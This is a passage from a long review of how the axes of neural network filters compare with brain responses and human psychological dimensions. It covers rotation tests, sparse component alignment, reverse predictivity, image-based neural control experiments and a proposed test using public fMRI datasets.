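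This suggests that the networks share more than their geometry, but a soft matching score can also drop for a less interesting reason. Suppose two networks have two units each, and each unit responds equally to the overall contrast of an image and to a property that no other unit tracks. Every unit then correlates at 0.5 with every unit in the other network, and the soft matching score is 0.5. Rotating one network by 45 degrees moves all the contrast into one of its units, which now correlates at 0.58 with the other network's units, and leaves none in the other. Soft matching has to use both units, so the score drops to 0.29, even though no unit matched one unit in the other network better than the other before the rotation. Semi-matching would pair each unit in the unrotated network with the contrast unit, and the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.58. A drop in the semi-matching score after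 rotation is therefore more convincing.

### Results between networks, people and brains

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues applied tests of this kind to several types of brain data and to convolutional networks trained on natural sights or sounds. They found axes that were consistent between different people, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense.

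In earlier work on geometry, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2024) analysed the Natural Scenes Dataset and found that people share a large number of principal axes "up to a rotation". This means that researchers can line up one person's responses with another's by rotating them. Khosla and colleagues found that the responses already line up to some extent without rotation.

They also report that the shared axes have practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons and less wiring to later areas. These advantages, along with the effect of the ReLU, would help explain why training pushes networks towards particular axes.

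The latest form of the test comes from research on language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) followed Khosla and colleagues' procedure, using semi-matching and counting strong negative correlations as matches. They added an upper limit, estimated by searching for the rotation with the best score, so that a system's original axes can be placed on a scale from random to the best rotation found.

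The study tested 12 language models on 627 sentences. The table shows the average correlation between matched units, or between matched units and voxels, on sentences left out of the matching. The brain data came from functional MRI scans of nine people, some of whom took part in both experiments.

| Comparison | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One language model with the others | 0.27 | 0.25 |
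| Language models with the brain, first reading experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Language models with the brain, second reading experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

Random rotation lowered the score only slightly, but it did so for every pair of models and, in both experiments, for every model compared with the brain. More than nine-tenths of the match between models remained after rotation, so shared geometry accounts for most of it. The best rotations scored much higher than the original axes, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

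According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in convolutional networks and in brain areas that process sights and sounds. This gives some support to the single-filter view. However, their search for the best rotation starts at the original axes. If it stops at a nearby solution, it will underestimate the upper limit and make the original axes look better than they are.

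One of their comparisons used people's ratings as the target instead of another network or a brain. People rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, such as sight, touch and the sense of the body's internal state. Rotation lowered the average correlation between these ratings and the best-matching units by 0.054, and the original axes did better in 11 of the 12 models. For ratings of how pleasant, arousing or controllable things are, the average drop was 0.032, and the original axes did better in nine models.

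This kind of evidence could link single filters with psychological dimensions. A match between two networks can show only that both learned the same axis, which people might never use. But the ratings are not dimensions from a model of similarity or attention, and an axis can match them better than a random mixture does and still match them poorly.

### What pooling neurons does to the axes

In functional MRI comparisons, each brain axis is the response of one voxel. A voxel pools many neurons, so its axis depends on what each neuron responds to and on which neurons happen to be close together.

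Suppose half the neurons in a brain region respond only to faces and the other half only to places. If they are evenly mixed, every voxel's response is 0.5 × faces + 0.5 × places. A network unit that responds only to faces will correlate with that response at about 0.71, assuming that the face and place responses vary independently and by the same amount. A unit that adds the two will correlate perfectly. The rotation test would therefore favour a network with the mixed unit over one with separate face and place units, even though every neuron in the region matches a unit in the second network.

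Now suppose that only the positions of these neurons change, so that they form clusters and one voxel's response is 0.9 × faces + 0.1 × places. The face unit's correlation with this voxel is 0.99, and the test favours the network with separate units for faces and places.

Shared axes across different people's voxels are evidence that neurons with similar responses cluster in similar ways across people. Such clustering is plausible in areas that respond selectively to faces or places. It also makes a match between a filter and a voxel more interesting, because the voxel's response probably reflects something many of its neurons share. But a filter that matches no voxel could still match many neurons scattered among others that respond differently.

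Pooling can also hide differences within a cluster. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes work by Le Chang and Doris Tsao, who found that neurons in face-selective areas represent a face by its position on about 50 shared axes. Each neuron's response rises steadily along a direction in this space. A voxel that pools thousands of these neurons might respond to almost any face, and its axis would then reveal little about how the neurons tell one face from another.

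### Looking for components beneath the voxels

Researchers can try to separate the responses that voxels mix together. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) did this for three pathways in the visual cortex in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*. The ventral stream supports object recognition, the dorsal stream helps guide actions, and the lateral stream processes motion and social information. Networks trained only to name objects had seemed to predict responses in all three about equally well, which is surprising if the pathways have different functions.

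Khosla and Williams had already found a hint that the axes might matter here. They compared four networks with scans of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Regression gave similar results for every combination of network and pathway. Soft matching gave higher scores for the ventral stream than for the other two pathways, and within the ventral stream, convolutional networks scored higher than transformers. They reported no rotated versions for this comparison, and soft matching depends on the overall geometry as well as the axes, so the differences could come from either.

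Marvi and colleagues' method, called sparse component alignment, has two stages. The first breaks down the scans from one pathway in one person using Bayesian non-negative matrix factorization:

D ≈ R × W

D is the table of measured responses, with a row for each image and a column for each voxel. R contains the response of each of 20 components to each image, and W contains the weight of each component in each voxel. No number in R or W can be negative. The method also assumes that large values are rare, which leads to a sparse solution. A voxel that responds to both faces and bodies can then have weights on two separate components.

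Marvi and colleagues used 20 components, following an earlier study of the ventral stream, and got similar results with 10 to 30. Because the procedure involves random sampling, they ran it 50 times for each of four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset.

In the second stage, they found each image's dominant component, the one with the highest response to it. They made a table that gives, for every pair of images, the fraction of runs in which the two had the same dominant component. For example, if two photographs shared one in 40 of the 50 runs, their entry would be 0.8. They made the same kind of table for each network, and the alignment score is the correlation between a network's table and a person's.

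Because the method doesn't need to match voxels with network units, it can compare systems of any size. Unlike most such comparisons, it also depends on the axes. When Marvi and colleagues rotated more of the axes in simulated data, or rotated them further, the alignment score fell, while the RSA similarity between the original and rotated data stayed high.

### Faces, scenes and food

To interpret the components, Marvi and colleagues asked people online to rate how prominent various things were in 1,000 images that all four participants had viewed in the scanner. In the ventral stream, the responses of the most consistent components correlated with ratings for faces (0.80), bodies (0.70), scenes (0.63), food (0.60) and text (0.44). The lateral stream had components for implied motion (0.66), group interactions (0.45), hand actions (0.45), spaces within arm's reach (0.31) and scenes (0.30).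 The dorsal stream's components were harder to interpret, although two correlated with ratings for implied motion (0.43) and scenes (0.39).

They applied the same factorization to seven networks. The trained networks had components for some of the same things, including faces, scenes, words and various animals, but the images that produced the strongest responses seemed to be related mainly by how they looked. The table compares AlexNet with the three pathways.

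| Comparison | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, untrained AlexNet | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| Regression, trained AlexNet | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| RSA, trained AlexNet | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Sparse component alignment, trained AlexNet | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

Regression shows no advantage for the ventral stream and gives the dorsal stream the highest score. With sparse component alignment, the ventral score is more than three times either of the others, which are close to the level of an untrained network. The other networks followed a similar pattern. Marvi and colleagues conclude that networks and the ventral stream have similar axes, and that standard methods don't detect this because rotating the axes doesn't change the scores those methods give.

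The comparison with RSA weakens that explanation. RSA is also largely insensitive to rotation, yet its ventral score is already more than one and a half times as high as the others, so some of the advantage must come from the overall geometry. To find out how much of the rest depends on the axes, researchers could rotate AlexNet's real responses and repeat the factorization. If the ventral advantage shrank to roughly its size under RSA, that would be good evidence that AlexNet's own axes produce the difference.

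Marvi and colleagues also tried a stricter comparison, which paired each of a network's 20 components with a different brain component and averaged the correlations. The average correlation was only modest in all three pathways. So the network and the ventral stream grouped images in somewhat similar ways, but their individual components did not match closely.

The next table shows how these results can occur together, using the responses of two brain components and two network components to four photographs.

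| Photograph | Brain, face component | Brain, scene component | Network, face component | Network, scene component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Person in a doorway | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Street | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mountain | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In both systems, the face component is dominant for the portrait and the doorway, and the scene component is dominant for the street and the mountain. The sparse component alignment score is therefore a perfect 1. But the two face components correlate at only 0.66, because they rank the photographs differently. The scene components also correlate at 0.66.

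The stricter comparison matters more for psychological dimensions, because a model such as Nosofsky's requires the distance between two objects on a dimension, not just which objects belong together. The modest component matches are therefore evidence against a close correspondence between the network's dimensions and the brain's, at least for the components this factorization finds.

### From components to psychological dimensions

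Sparse component alignment also doesn't test single filters. AlexNet's components are patterns across many units in its last pooling layer, just as the brain's components are patterns across many voxels. The score can be high even if each dimension is spread over hundreds of filters, as long as the factorization finds similar combinations in both systems.

As with SPoSE, the components also depend on the method's constraints and on the choice of photographs. If most pictures of food also showed plates, the brain's food component and the network's could both include plates for that reason alone. The low scores for the lateral and dorsal streams show that using the same method and images isn't enough to produce a high score, but they don't establish that the method has found the axes either system uses.

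A face component is also not obviously a dimension of the kind that cognitive models use. Its correlation of 0.80 with ratings of how prominent faces are could come almost entirely from the difference between photographs with and without faces. Recalculating the correlation using only the photographs that contain faces would test this. If it remained high, the component would be tracking how much of a face each image shows. Even then, it would be closest to a dimension such as "head-related" in THINGS, which is itself nearly a category. It would not help to explain how people tell faces apart or why they find two faces similar.

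Marvi and colleagues compared their tables with the behaviour of four people who had arranged some of the images by similarity. The distances in these arrangements matched the tables from the ventral stream and the trained networks better than those from the other two pathways. The dominant components therefore preserve some of the information people use to judge similarity. But this comparison, like RSA, uses a whole table at once, so it can't show whether any one component corresponds to a property that people could attend to separately.

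Recordings from inside the human brain offer more promising candidates. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* describes recording channels whose responses changed steadily along a direction in a network's feature space. These made up 41% of the channels tested in the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and 44% in the right. One channel's direction ran from natural to artificial objects, and another's, in the nearby inferior temporal gyrus, followed animacy. A person could plausibly compare objects along either direction. However, the researchers found the directions by regression from many network features, which works equally well if the features are rotated. The recordings therefore suggest that parts of the brain have graded, recognisable axes, but they don't suggest that any single filter in the network has the same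 axes.

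## Predicting filters from neurons, and steering neurons with designed images

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a network's filters. It can score well even if most of those filters have no counterpart in the brain, because the regression can give them little weight. Some researchers therefore reverse the regression and predict each network unit from recorded neurons. An encoding model can also score well by using a property that merely coincides with the right one in photographs. To test for this, other researchers use a model to design images that should change a neuron's firing by a set amount, then check whether the firing changes as predicted.

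### Predicting network units from neurons

Suppose a network has three units, for roundness, redness and grass, and these properties vary independently. One neuron responds to roundness + redness and another to roundness − redness. The units predict both neurons perfectly, so the score for predicting neurons from units (forward predictivity) is 100%. The neurons predict the roundness and redness units perfectly but carry no information about grass, so the score for predicting units from neurons (reverse predictivity), averaged over the three units, is 67%.

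In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) applied this idea to recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the main set of 1,320 images showed ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings.

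For each network unit k, the reverse regression finds the weights v_n that best predict the unit's response to image x:

f̂_k(x) = Σ_n v_n y_n(x) + b

where y_n(x) is the response of neuron n. The noise is now in the predictors, because a trained network normally gives the same response every time it processes an image. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, corrected for noise in a follow-up study much as Marjieh and colleagues did for similarity ratings, using the reliabilities of both sets of responses. They then squared the corrected correlation to get the share of variance explained.

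Muzellec and Kar found that networks explaining about half the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that could not be predicted from the neurons. They call the units that can be predicted well "common" and the others "unique". They found no such asymmetry when they predicted one monkey's neurons from another's, and they take this as confirmation that the mismatch between networks and brains is real.

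The comparison between monkeys helps, but its symmetry doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that researchers sampled too few neurons. They record from a tiny fraction of the neurons in inferotemporal cortex, and two small samples could predict each other equally well in both directions even if both missed most of what the cortex represents. Suppose a network's responses vary equally along 500 independent directions and the researchers have 200 recording sites. The regression can then recover at most 200 of those directions, or 40% of the variance, even if the cortex contains all 500. (Real responses vary much more along some directions than others, so the limit is usually less severe.) Researchers could check for this by recording only 200 units from one copy of a network and measuring how well they predict the units of another copy.

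Reverse predictivity can also provide evidence about a network's axes, which an encoding model cannot. If we rotate the roundness and grass units in the example by 45 degrees, the average reverse score stays at 67%, but the three units' scores change from 100%, 100% and 0% to 50%, 100% and 50%. A clean split between common and unique units would therefore suggest that the network's own axes separate what the brain represents from what it doesn't. To test this, researchers could compare the spread of scores in a real layer with the spread after random rotations. However, even a filter with a perfect score might match only a weighted sum of neurons rather than any single neuron.

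There is also some evidence from people. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that researchers should compare a network with a brain the way they compare two brains, by predicting each from the other. Using the Natural Scenes Dataset, they tested networks trained with different goals and degrees of pressure to place similar units close together. Predicting voxels from units hardly distinguished these networks, but predicting units from voxels did. It favoured networks trained with moderate pressure, which had also best reproduced the layout of visual cortex in earlier work. Placing similar units together may make a layer more redundant and so easier to predict, which could explain part of the advantage.

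Thobani and colleagues also found that soft matching, which pairs individual units, predicted one person's voxels from another's much worse than ridge regression did. So although people's voxels share axes to some extent, most of what they have in common appears only after mixing voxels. Thobani and colleagues suspect that the best description lies in between, with small groups of neurons that correspond across brains but whose members can mix.

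### Are the shared units the ones that matter for behaviour?

If the common units are also the ones that explain how people see, researchers looking for psychological dimensions could search far fewer filters. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, compared the units that neurons predicted best with those they predicted worst. Across object categories, the best-predicted units were better at predicting how well people and macaques told objects apart. Similarly, the neurons that another monkey's neurons predicted best were better at predicting human behaviour.

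This result is promising, but it may have a simple cause. Inferotemporal cortex carries a lot of information about which object is present. A unit that separates bears from chairs is therefore likely to be predictable from neurons there, and also useful for predicting who confuses a bear with a chair. A unit that responds to grass in the background would be neither. To find out whether common units share anything more with human vision, researchers could compare common and unique units that separate the ten objects equally well. Even then, the comparison would be based on telling objects apart, which is a different task from judging how similar they are.

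### Making a network easier to predict

Kostousov and colleagues tried to reduce the asymmetry by changing how a network spreads its responses across dimensions. In visual cortex, variance declines as 1/n, where n ranks the dimensions by size. This is the α = 1 case of 1/n^α, and a larger α means a faster decline. During training, they added a penalty proportional to the difference between a layer's α and a chosen target.

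The network was a ResNet-50 that learned without labels by matching pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. Kostousov and colleagues trained versions with different targets and compared them with recordings from 168 sites in macaque inferotemporal cortex. The recordings covered 3,200 images, each shown 50 times.

Without the penalty, the average reverse score was 12%. In the networks with the fastest decline, where α was between 1.2 and 1.6, it rose to 29%. A combined score, which is low if either direction is poor, rose from about 20% to 31%. Its formula is

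combined = 2FR/(F + R)

where F is the forward score and R the reverse score. Kostousov and colleagues describe the accompanying loss in forward predictivity as modest. Working backwards from these rounded averages, however, the forward score must have fallen from roughly 60% to 33%. The two directions became more equal partly because the network got much worse at predicting neurons.

The reverse scores may also have improved because there was less to predict. As α rose, the network's responses became concentrated in fewer dimensions. Kostousov and colleagues measured this as 1/Σp², where p is each dimension's share of the variance. Four equal dimensions count as 4 by this measure, but if one has 70% of the variance and the others 10% each, they count as 1.9. A small sample of neurons can recover a few large dimensions more easily than many small ones. A network in which every unit measured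 how animal-like an image is could therefore get an excellent reverse score and still be a very poor model of visual cortex. The largest gains also came when α was higher than the value of about 1 reported for visual cortex, so they don't seem to come from copying the brain's balance of dimensions.

More encouraging results appear in the abstract of a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*. Making networks larger or optimising them for a single task improved forward predictivity but reduced reverse predictivity, while training them on several behaviourally meaningful tasks could improve both. Discarding dimensions alone would not be expected to improve both. The result for size matters when searching a network for human dimensions, because a larger layer might predict the brain better even though a smaller share of its filters have counterparts in the brain.

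### Moving a neuron through 11 levels

Even a filter that neurons predict well on photographs might respond to a different property than the neurons do. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for this by changing the images and checking whether real neurons responded as the network predicted. By contrast, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues had edited photographs to check what a network's dimensions responded to.

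The researchers recorded from face-selective areas of inferotemporal cortex in two macaques and fitted two encoding models to each site's responses to 800 photographs. One model used a standard ResNet-50, and the other used a "robust" version trained to cope with small image changes designed to mislead it. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well, as often happens when networks are compared with brain data.

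Prince and colleagues then altered ten photographs using a method called feature accentuation. It calculates which small changes to an image would raise or lower the model's prediction, applies them, and repeats this until the prediction reaches a target. Each photograph yielded 11 images, whose predicted responses rose in steps from below that of the original to above it. The monkeys saw these images the next day. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and measured responses at the five most reliable sites in each monkey.

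| Monkey | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The robust network's images seemed to emphasise the contours of whole faces, while the standard network's images relied more on local textures such as hair and fur. Faces and hair usually appear together in photographs, so a model that relied on hair could still predict the responses of a face-selective site quite well. Adding hair to an image would then raise the predicted response without much affecting the neurons.

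A high correlation means that the responses rose steadily, but they could still have risen much less than the model predicted. The sample was also small, with ten sites in two monkeys, all in face-selective areas. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes a larger experiment with five macaques and ten networks, including AlexNet, ResNets and vision transformers. It covered two earlier visual areas, V3 and V4, as well as the front part of inferotemporal cortex. Most networks predicted responses to photographs about equally well, but only the robust ones consistently controlled the neurons, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026) adds that the 11 target levels extended far beyond the neurons' usual range of responses.

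The successful networks included a robust transformer and a robust ResNet, so good control doesn't depend on convolutional filters. Training mattered more. The standard networks failed, which fits the view that networks rely on different image properties. But since the robust networks succeeded, this seems to be a problem with ordinary training rather than with all networks.

### Why good predictions can go with poor control

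Another possible explanation for the standard network's failure is that it contains the right direction, but the regression found a slightly different one. In *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain how such a small error can ruin control while hardly affecting prediction.

Suppose a neuron responds only to face shape, which varies across photographs with a standard deviation of 1. The network also has a feature for fine texture, which varies independently of shape but with a standard deviation of only 0.1. With a limited number of noisy recordings, the regression arrives at

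prediction = 1 × shape + 2 × texture

The weight on texture should be 0. But texture varies so little in photographs that the wrong weight adds only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the standard deviation of the error, and the prediction still correlates at 0.98 with the neuron's true response.

To raise the prediction efficiently, an image generator changes each feature in proportion to its weight. It might add 1 to shape and 2 to texture, which raises the prediction by 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Texture doesn't affect the neuron, so its response rises by only 1. Most of the change to the image is in texture, which rarely varies so much in real photographs.

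The example also accounts for why, in the larger experiment that Wang and colleagues report, some models that could not control neurons themselves could still predict which images from other models would work. If a better model adds 5 to shape and leaves texture unchanged, the faulty model correctly predicts an increase of 5. The example also fits their finding that the models that failed at control tended to make fine-grained changes that had little effect on the neurons.

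Poor control is therefore weaker evidence against a network's features than it seems. But the theory uses a simplified linear model, and real networks may also lack the right features. Researchers could separate the two explanations by refitting the regression with the failed images included. If the standard network then controlled the neurons on new images, it must already have contained a suitable direction. If it still failed, its features would more likely be the problem.

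The models in these experiments use weighted sums of many units, so their success in controlling neurons supports the idea that useful dimensions are directions spread across filters. But it doesn't show that the brain treats those directions as separate dimensions, because researchers can also steer brain activity along mixtures they picked themselves. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), researchers altered images to move the activity of ten recording sites in macaque inferotemporal cortex along directions chosen in advance, each a mixture of several sites. Across four experiments in three animals, activity moved several times as far along the chosen direction as in other directions.

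A more direct test of the single-filter view would apply feature accentuation to single filters and to random mixtures of filters, then compare the effects on neurons. If accentuating single filters controlled the responses of individual neurons more precisely, that would be evidence that networks and brains share axes, and it would not depend on which features happen to occur together in photographs.

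### Images that make models disagree

Most photographs do little to distinguish two models that make nearly the same predictions. If the predictions for a photograph differ by 0.2 and the noise in a single recording has a standard deviation of 1, it takes about 100 repetitions for the difference to reach two standard errors. An image on which the predictions differ by 2 needs only one presentation.

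In 2020, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and others proposed designing such images, which they called "controversial stimuli". These images are particularly useful for testing the third view because they can separate properties that coincide in photographs. Kriegeskorte discusses the approach in the Zuckerman Institute's August 2026 interview, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*.

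Prince and colleagues used controversial images to compare their two ResNets. They generated some images that the standard network predicted would produce strong firing and the robust network predicted would produce weak firing, and others with the reverse predictions. Only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. Wang (2025) adds, in *Talk at VSS2025 Symposium Model-optimized stimuli*, that the neurons' firing fell for images designed to raise the standard network's prediction and lower the robust network's, and rose for images designed to do the opposite.

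Wang concludes that the two networks share the features needed to predict responses to photographs, but that the standard network's additional features are more often spurious. This reading is reasonable, but the experiment can only rank the models it includes. A third model could make the same predictions as the robust network for every image and still respond to something different. The images also come from the models' fitted predictions, so an error in the regression weights could produce a disagreement even if both networks had the right features.

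### Controlling responses in human visual cortex

All of these designed-image experiments used monkeys. In people, Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues (*In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex*, 2024) chose images to control functional MRI responses. To find out what different visual areas represent, they looked for images that made two areas respond alike or differently.

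They fitted encoding models to each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and used them to predict responses to all 73,000 images. For V1 and V4, for example, they looked for images that should activate both areas, suppress both, or activate one and suppress the other. The images predicted to activate V1 and suppress V4 were full of fine detail, as in pictures of green vegetation. Those predicted to do the opposite showed objects on plain backgrounds, such as an airplane in the sky.

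The vegetation and planes were incidental. When Gifford and colleagues repeated the search with other image collections, the chosen images still differed in fine detail and object-like shapes, but they didn't always show plants or planes. The researchers then generated new images, adjusted them until they had the intended effect on the predicted responses, and simplified them as much as possible while keeping that effect. This produced fine repeating patterns for V1 and small object-like shapes on a plain background for V4. Simplifying images this way could also help identify what a filter responds to, because it removes coincidental properties.

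Gifford and colleagues showed the selected photographs to six new people in a scanner. The images had the intended effects on V1 and V4, except that those meant to activate V4 while suppressing V1 did not significantly raise V4's average response. Predictions for V4 were already less accurate. For new photographs, they explained 53% of the variance that any model could explain, compared with 78% for V1.

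They also selected sets of images that made the RSA score between V1 and V4 high or low, and the sets had the same effect in the new participants. Many images in the high-scoring sets had a uniform region, such as sky, in the upper half. Both areas have voxels that respond to particular parts of the visual field, and the voxels for the upper part responded less when there was only sky there, so both areas separated pictures with sky from pictures without it. The same two brain areas can look similar or different depending on the photographs, which is another reason not to treat a single RSA score as a fixed fact about a network and a brain.

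Researchers can also synthesise images to activate human brain areas. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) did this in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, using an encoding model based on several layers of Inception V3, a convolutional network. Such methods work with voxels or whole brain areas, so they can't show whether a filter matches individual neurons.

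### Linking neurons to what people attend to

Most of these studies recorded responses while subjects just looked at images, but attention to a psychological dimension depends on the task. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) recorded from 155 and 109 reliable sites in two macaques, which saw the same 1,320 images during passive viewing and during an object discrimination task. Across 38 networks, forward predictivity was modestly but significantly lower during the task. According to the abstract, the same was true of reverse predictivity, but the reported overall test found no significant difference (p = 0.577). In both directions, the drop was larger 170 to 200 milliseconds after an image appeared than in the earliest responses.

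Neural responses during the task were also better at predicting which images were easy or hard to recognise. Fide and colleagues calculated how the neurons' responses changed between passive viewing and the task, then applied the same change to the networks' responses. This made the networks better at predicting behaviour. Some of the neural activity that matters for behaviour is therefore missing or weaker when animals view images passively. A filter that matches the brain during passive viewing may match it less well when someone is using a particular dimension.

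None of the experiments asked people to compare the designed images. If accentuating one filter made objects rounder and moved a macaque neuron's response smoothly through all 11 levels, the filter and the neuron would probably respond to the same property. But people might judge the objects by what they are used for, or be unable to attend to that kind of roundness separately from size. Only people's judgements of the same images, made while attending to different properties, could show whether the filter corresponds to a dimension they use.

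## Designing a test with brain scans of people viewing natural images

To choose between the three views, a laboratory needs network responses, brain scans and human judgements for the same photographs. Public datasets already contain most of these. The test also needs a scoring method that depends on the network's axes, and a check on what happens when people attend to one property. No published study appears to have combined all these steps, so the design in this section is a proposal, except for steps attributed to a named study.

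### Choosing a dataset

Three public datasets, NSD, THINGS and BOLD5000, are obvious candidates. To collect NSD, Allen, St-Yves and colleagues gave 14 people a trial scan and invited the eight with the best data to continue for up to 40 sessions (*A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*). Hebart and colleagues scanned fewer people for THINGS but chose the objects more systematically. For BOLD5000, Chang, Pyles and colleagues took photographs from three collections popular in computer vision (*BOLD5000, a public fMRI dataset while viewing 5000 visual images*, 2019). According to *DNNBrain*, 1,000 of these show indoor or outdoor scenes, 2,000 show several objects and 1,916 mostly show one. *Improving the accuracy of single-trial fMRI response estimates using GLMsingle* gives the number of times images were repeated.

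| | NSD | THINGS functional MRI | BOLD5000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 3 | 4, one of whom left after 9 of 15 sessions |
| Different images per person | 9,000 to 10,000 | 8,740 | 4,916 for a full set |
| Repetitions | Up to 3 per image | 12 for 100 test images, 1 for the rest | 4 for 112 images, 3 for one, 1 for the rest |
| Time per image | 4 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Variety | Everyday scenes, with 80 labelled categories | 720 types of object, 12 photographs of each | Scenes, groups of objects and single objects |
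| Linked judgements | Similarity arrangements for some images | 4.7 million odd-one-out choices | No comparable set |

THINGS is the best choice for the main test because it has the human dimensions and its 12 photographs per object vary the object's appearance without changing what it is. NSD's photographs come from a collection in which some categories, such as giraffes and toilets, are heavily represented and others, such as dogs and frisbees, often appear together, so a filter for dogs could look like a filter for frisbees. NSD is still valuable for repeating the brain analysis in more people with more reliable data.

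### Turning each filter into a number

*THINGSvision* (Muttenthaler and Hebart, 2021), which presents a toolbox for extracting network responses, recommends comparing early visual areas with convolutional or pooling layers and later areas with fully connected layers. Fully connected layers have no filters, so this test should use convolutional layers for both early and later areas. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, with 4,224 filters in total.

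After pooling, each of the 512 filters at the end of VGG-16's fourth block has a 14 × 14 map, which makes 100,352 numbers per image. Averaging each map reduces these to 512, one per filter. Averaging over the whole image is reasonable for higher visual areas, but a voxel in early visual cortex responds to only a small part of the visual field. Both NSD and THINGS include separate scans that locate this part for each voxel. For early areas, researchers could average each filter's map over only the matching part of the photograph.

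### Finding reliable voxels

Some voxels respond so inconsistently that no model could predict them. Allen and colleagues estimate each voxel's noise ceiling from repeated images. They first rescale the voxel's responses within each session to have a variance of 1. The average variance across repetitions of the same image is the noise variance, and 1 minus this is the signal variance. The ceiling, as a percentage of variance, is

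NC = 100 × s² / (s² + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise, and n is the number of repetitions that researchers average.

If a voxel's noise variance is 0.8, its signal variance is 0.2 and s² is 0.25. Its ceiling is then 0.25/1.25 = 20% for a single viewing, 43% for the average of three viewings and 75% for the average of 12. This voxel would therefore look much more predictable on the 100 repeated test images in THINGS than on the rest, which each person saw once. In NSD, the ceiling for a typical voxel in visual cortex was 36% after averaging three viewings, which limits any model's correlation with the voxel to 0.60.

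Allen and colleagues also used s to compare datasets, by multiplying the number of trials by s². On this measure, NSD is about 22 times as large as BOLD5000, so BOLD5000 is better suited to checking a finding than to searching thousands of filters for a new one.

Researchers should discard voxels with very low ceilings before dividing any score by the ceiling, because dividing by a very small number greatly magnifies small errors. If the ceiling is 2%, a model that explains 1% of the variance gets a corrected score of 50%. Contier and colleagues required a ceiling above 5% when they summarised how well dimensions and categories explained the scans.

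The formula assumes that the signal depends only on the image. If someone notices an object's shape on one viewing and its colour on the next, the formula treats the resulting difference in brain response as noise, although a theory of attention may need to explain that difference. Repetition can also change the response. NSD participants had to say in the scanner whether they had seen each photograph before, so the third viewing was a different experience from the first.

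### Pairing filters with human dimensions

Researchers next split the 720 object types into two halves of 360, keeping all photographs of the same type together. If six of the 12 giraffe photographs went into each half, a filter that responded to giraffes would score well in both without matching any broader dimension. In NSD, researchers would also have to drop photographs that contain categories from both halves, such as a dog from one and a frisbee from the other.

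A stricter split would keep broad groups apart, with all the animals in one half and all the vehicles in the other. That would be a good test for roundness or redness, but not for the animal dimension, which would hardly vary within either half.

Researchers correlate every filter with each of the 66 human dimensions on the first half and choose the best filter for each dimension. They then recalculate the correlations for the same pairs on the second half. Even if none of a layer's 512 filters had anything to do with roundness, the best of them would by chance correlate with it at about 0.16 across 360 objects. On the second half, that filter's correlation would fall to around zero.

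Contier and colleagues used CLIP, itself a neural network, to get each photograph's values on the psychological dimensions, so a filter that matched those values might only be similar to CLIP rather than to human judgement. One solution is to average each filter's response over the 12 photographs of an object and compare the average with the object's published value, though that value came from people's judgements of a single photograph.

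New human ratings would be better, but ten ratings of every photograph on all 66 dimensions would take about 5.7 million answers. Limiting this to twenty dimensions and two photographs of each object would take 288,000, fewer than the new judgements Marjieh and colleagues collected. Those ratings could be the main test, with the averaged responses as a check on the other dimensions.

### Controls

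A correlation of 0.55 between a filter and roundness is hard to interpret without a comparison. The most important comparison is the rotation test, which repeats the pairing step using randomly rotated axes, each a mixture of filters, in place of the filters. After a thousand rotations, researchers can see how often a mixture correlates with a dimension such as roundness as strongly as a single filter does.

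Rotation also changes the shape of the distribution of responses across objects. A filter's response may be near zero for most objects and high for a few, as is true of many human dimensions, while a mixture of hundreds of filters tends to be closer to a bell curve. This difference alone could make the real filters match human dimensions better than the rotated ones. Researchers should therefore repeat the comparison using the rank order of objects, which removes much of the effect of shape.

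An untrained network of the same design shows how much of the match comes from the architecture and the photographs. Muttenthaler and Hebart recommend randomly initialised networks for this purpose. It is better to use several, each with different random weights, because a single set might be unusually good or bad. This control is essential because, as the earlier result showed, trained and untrained networks can predict early visual areas equally well.

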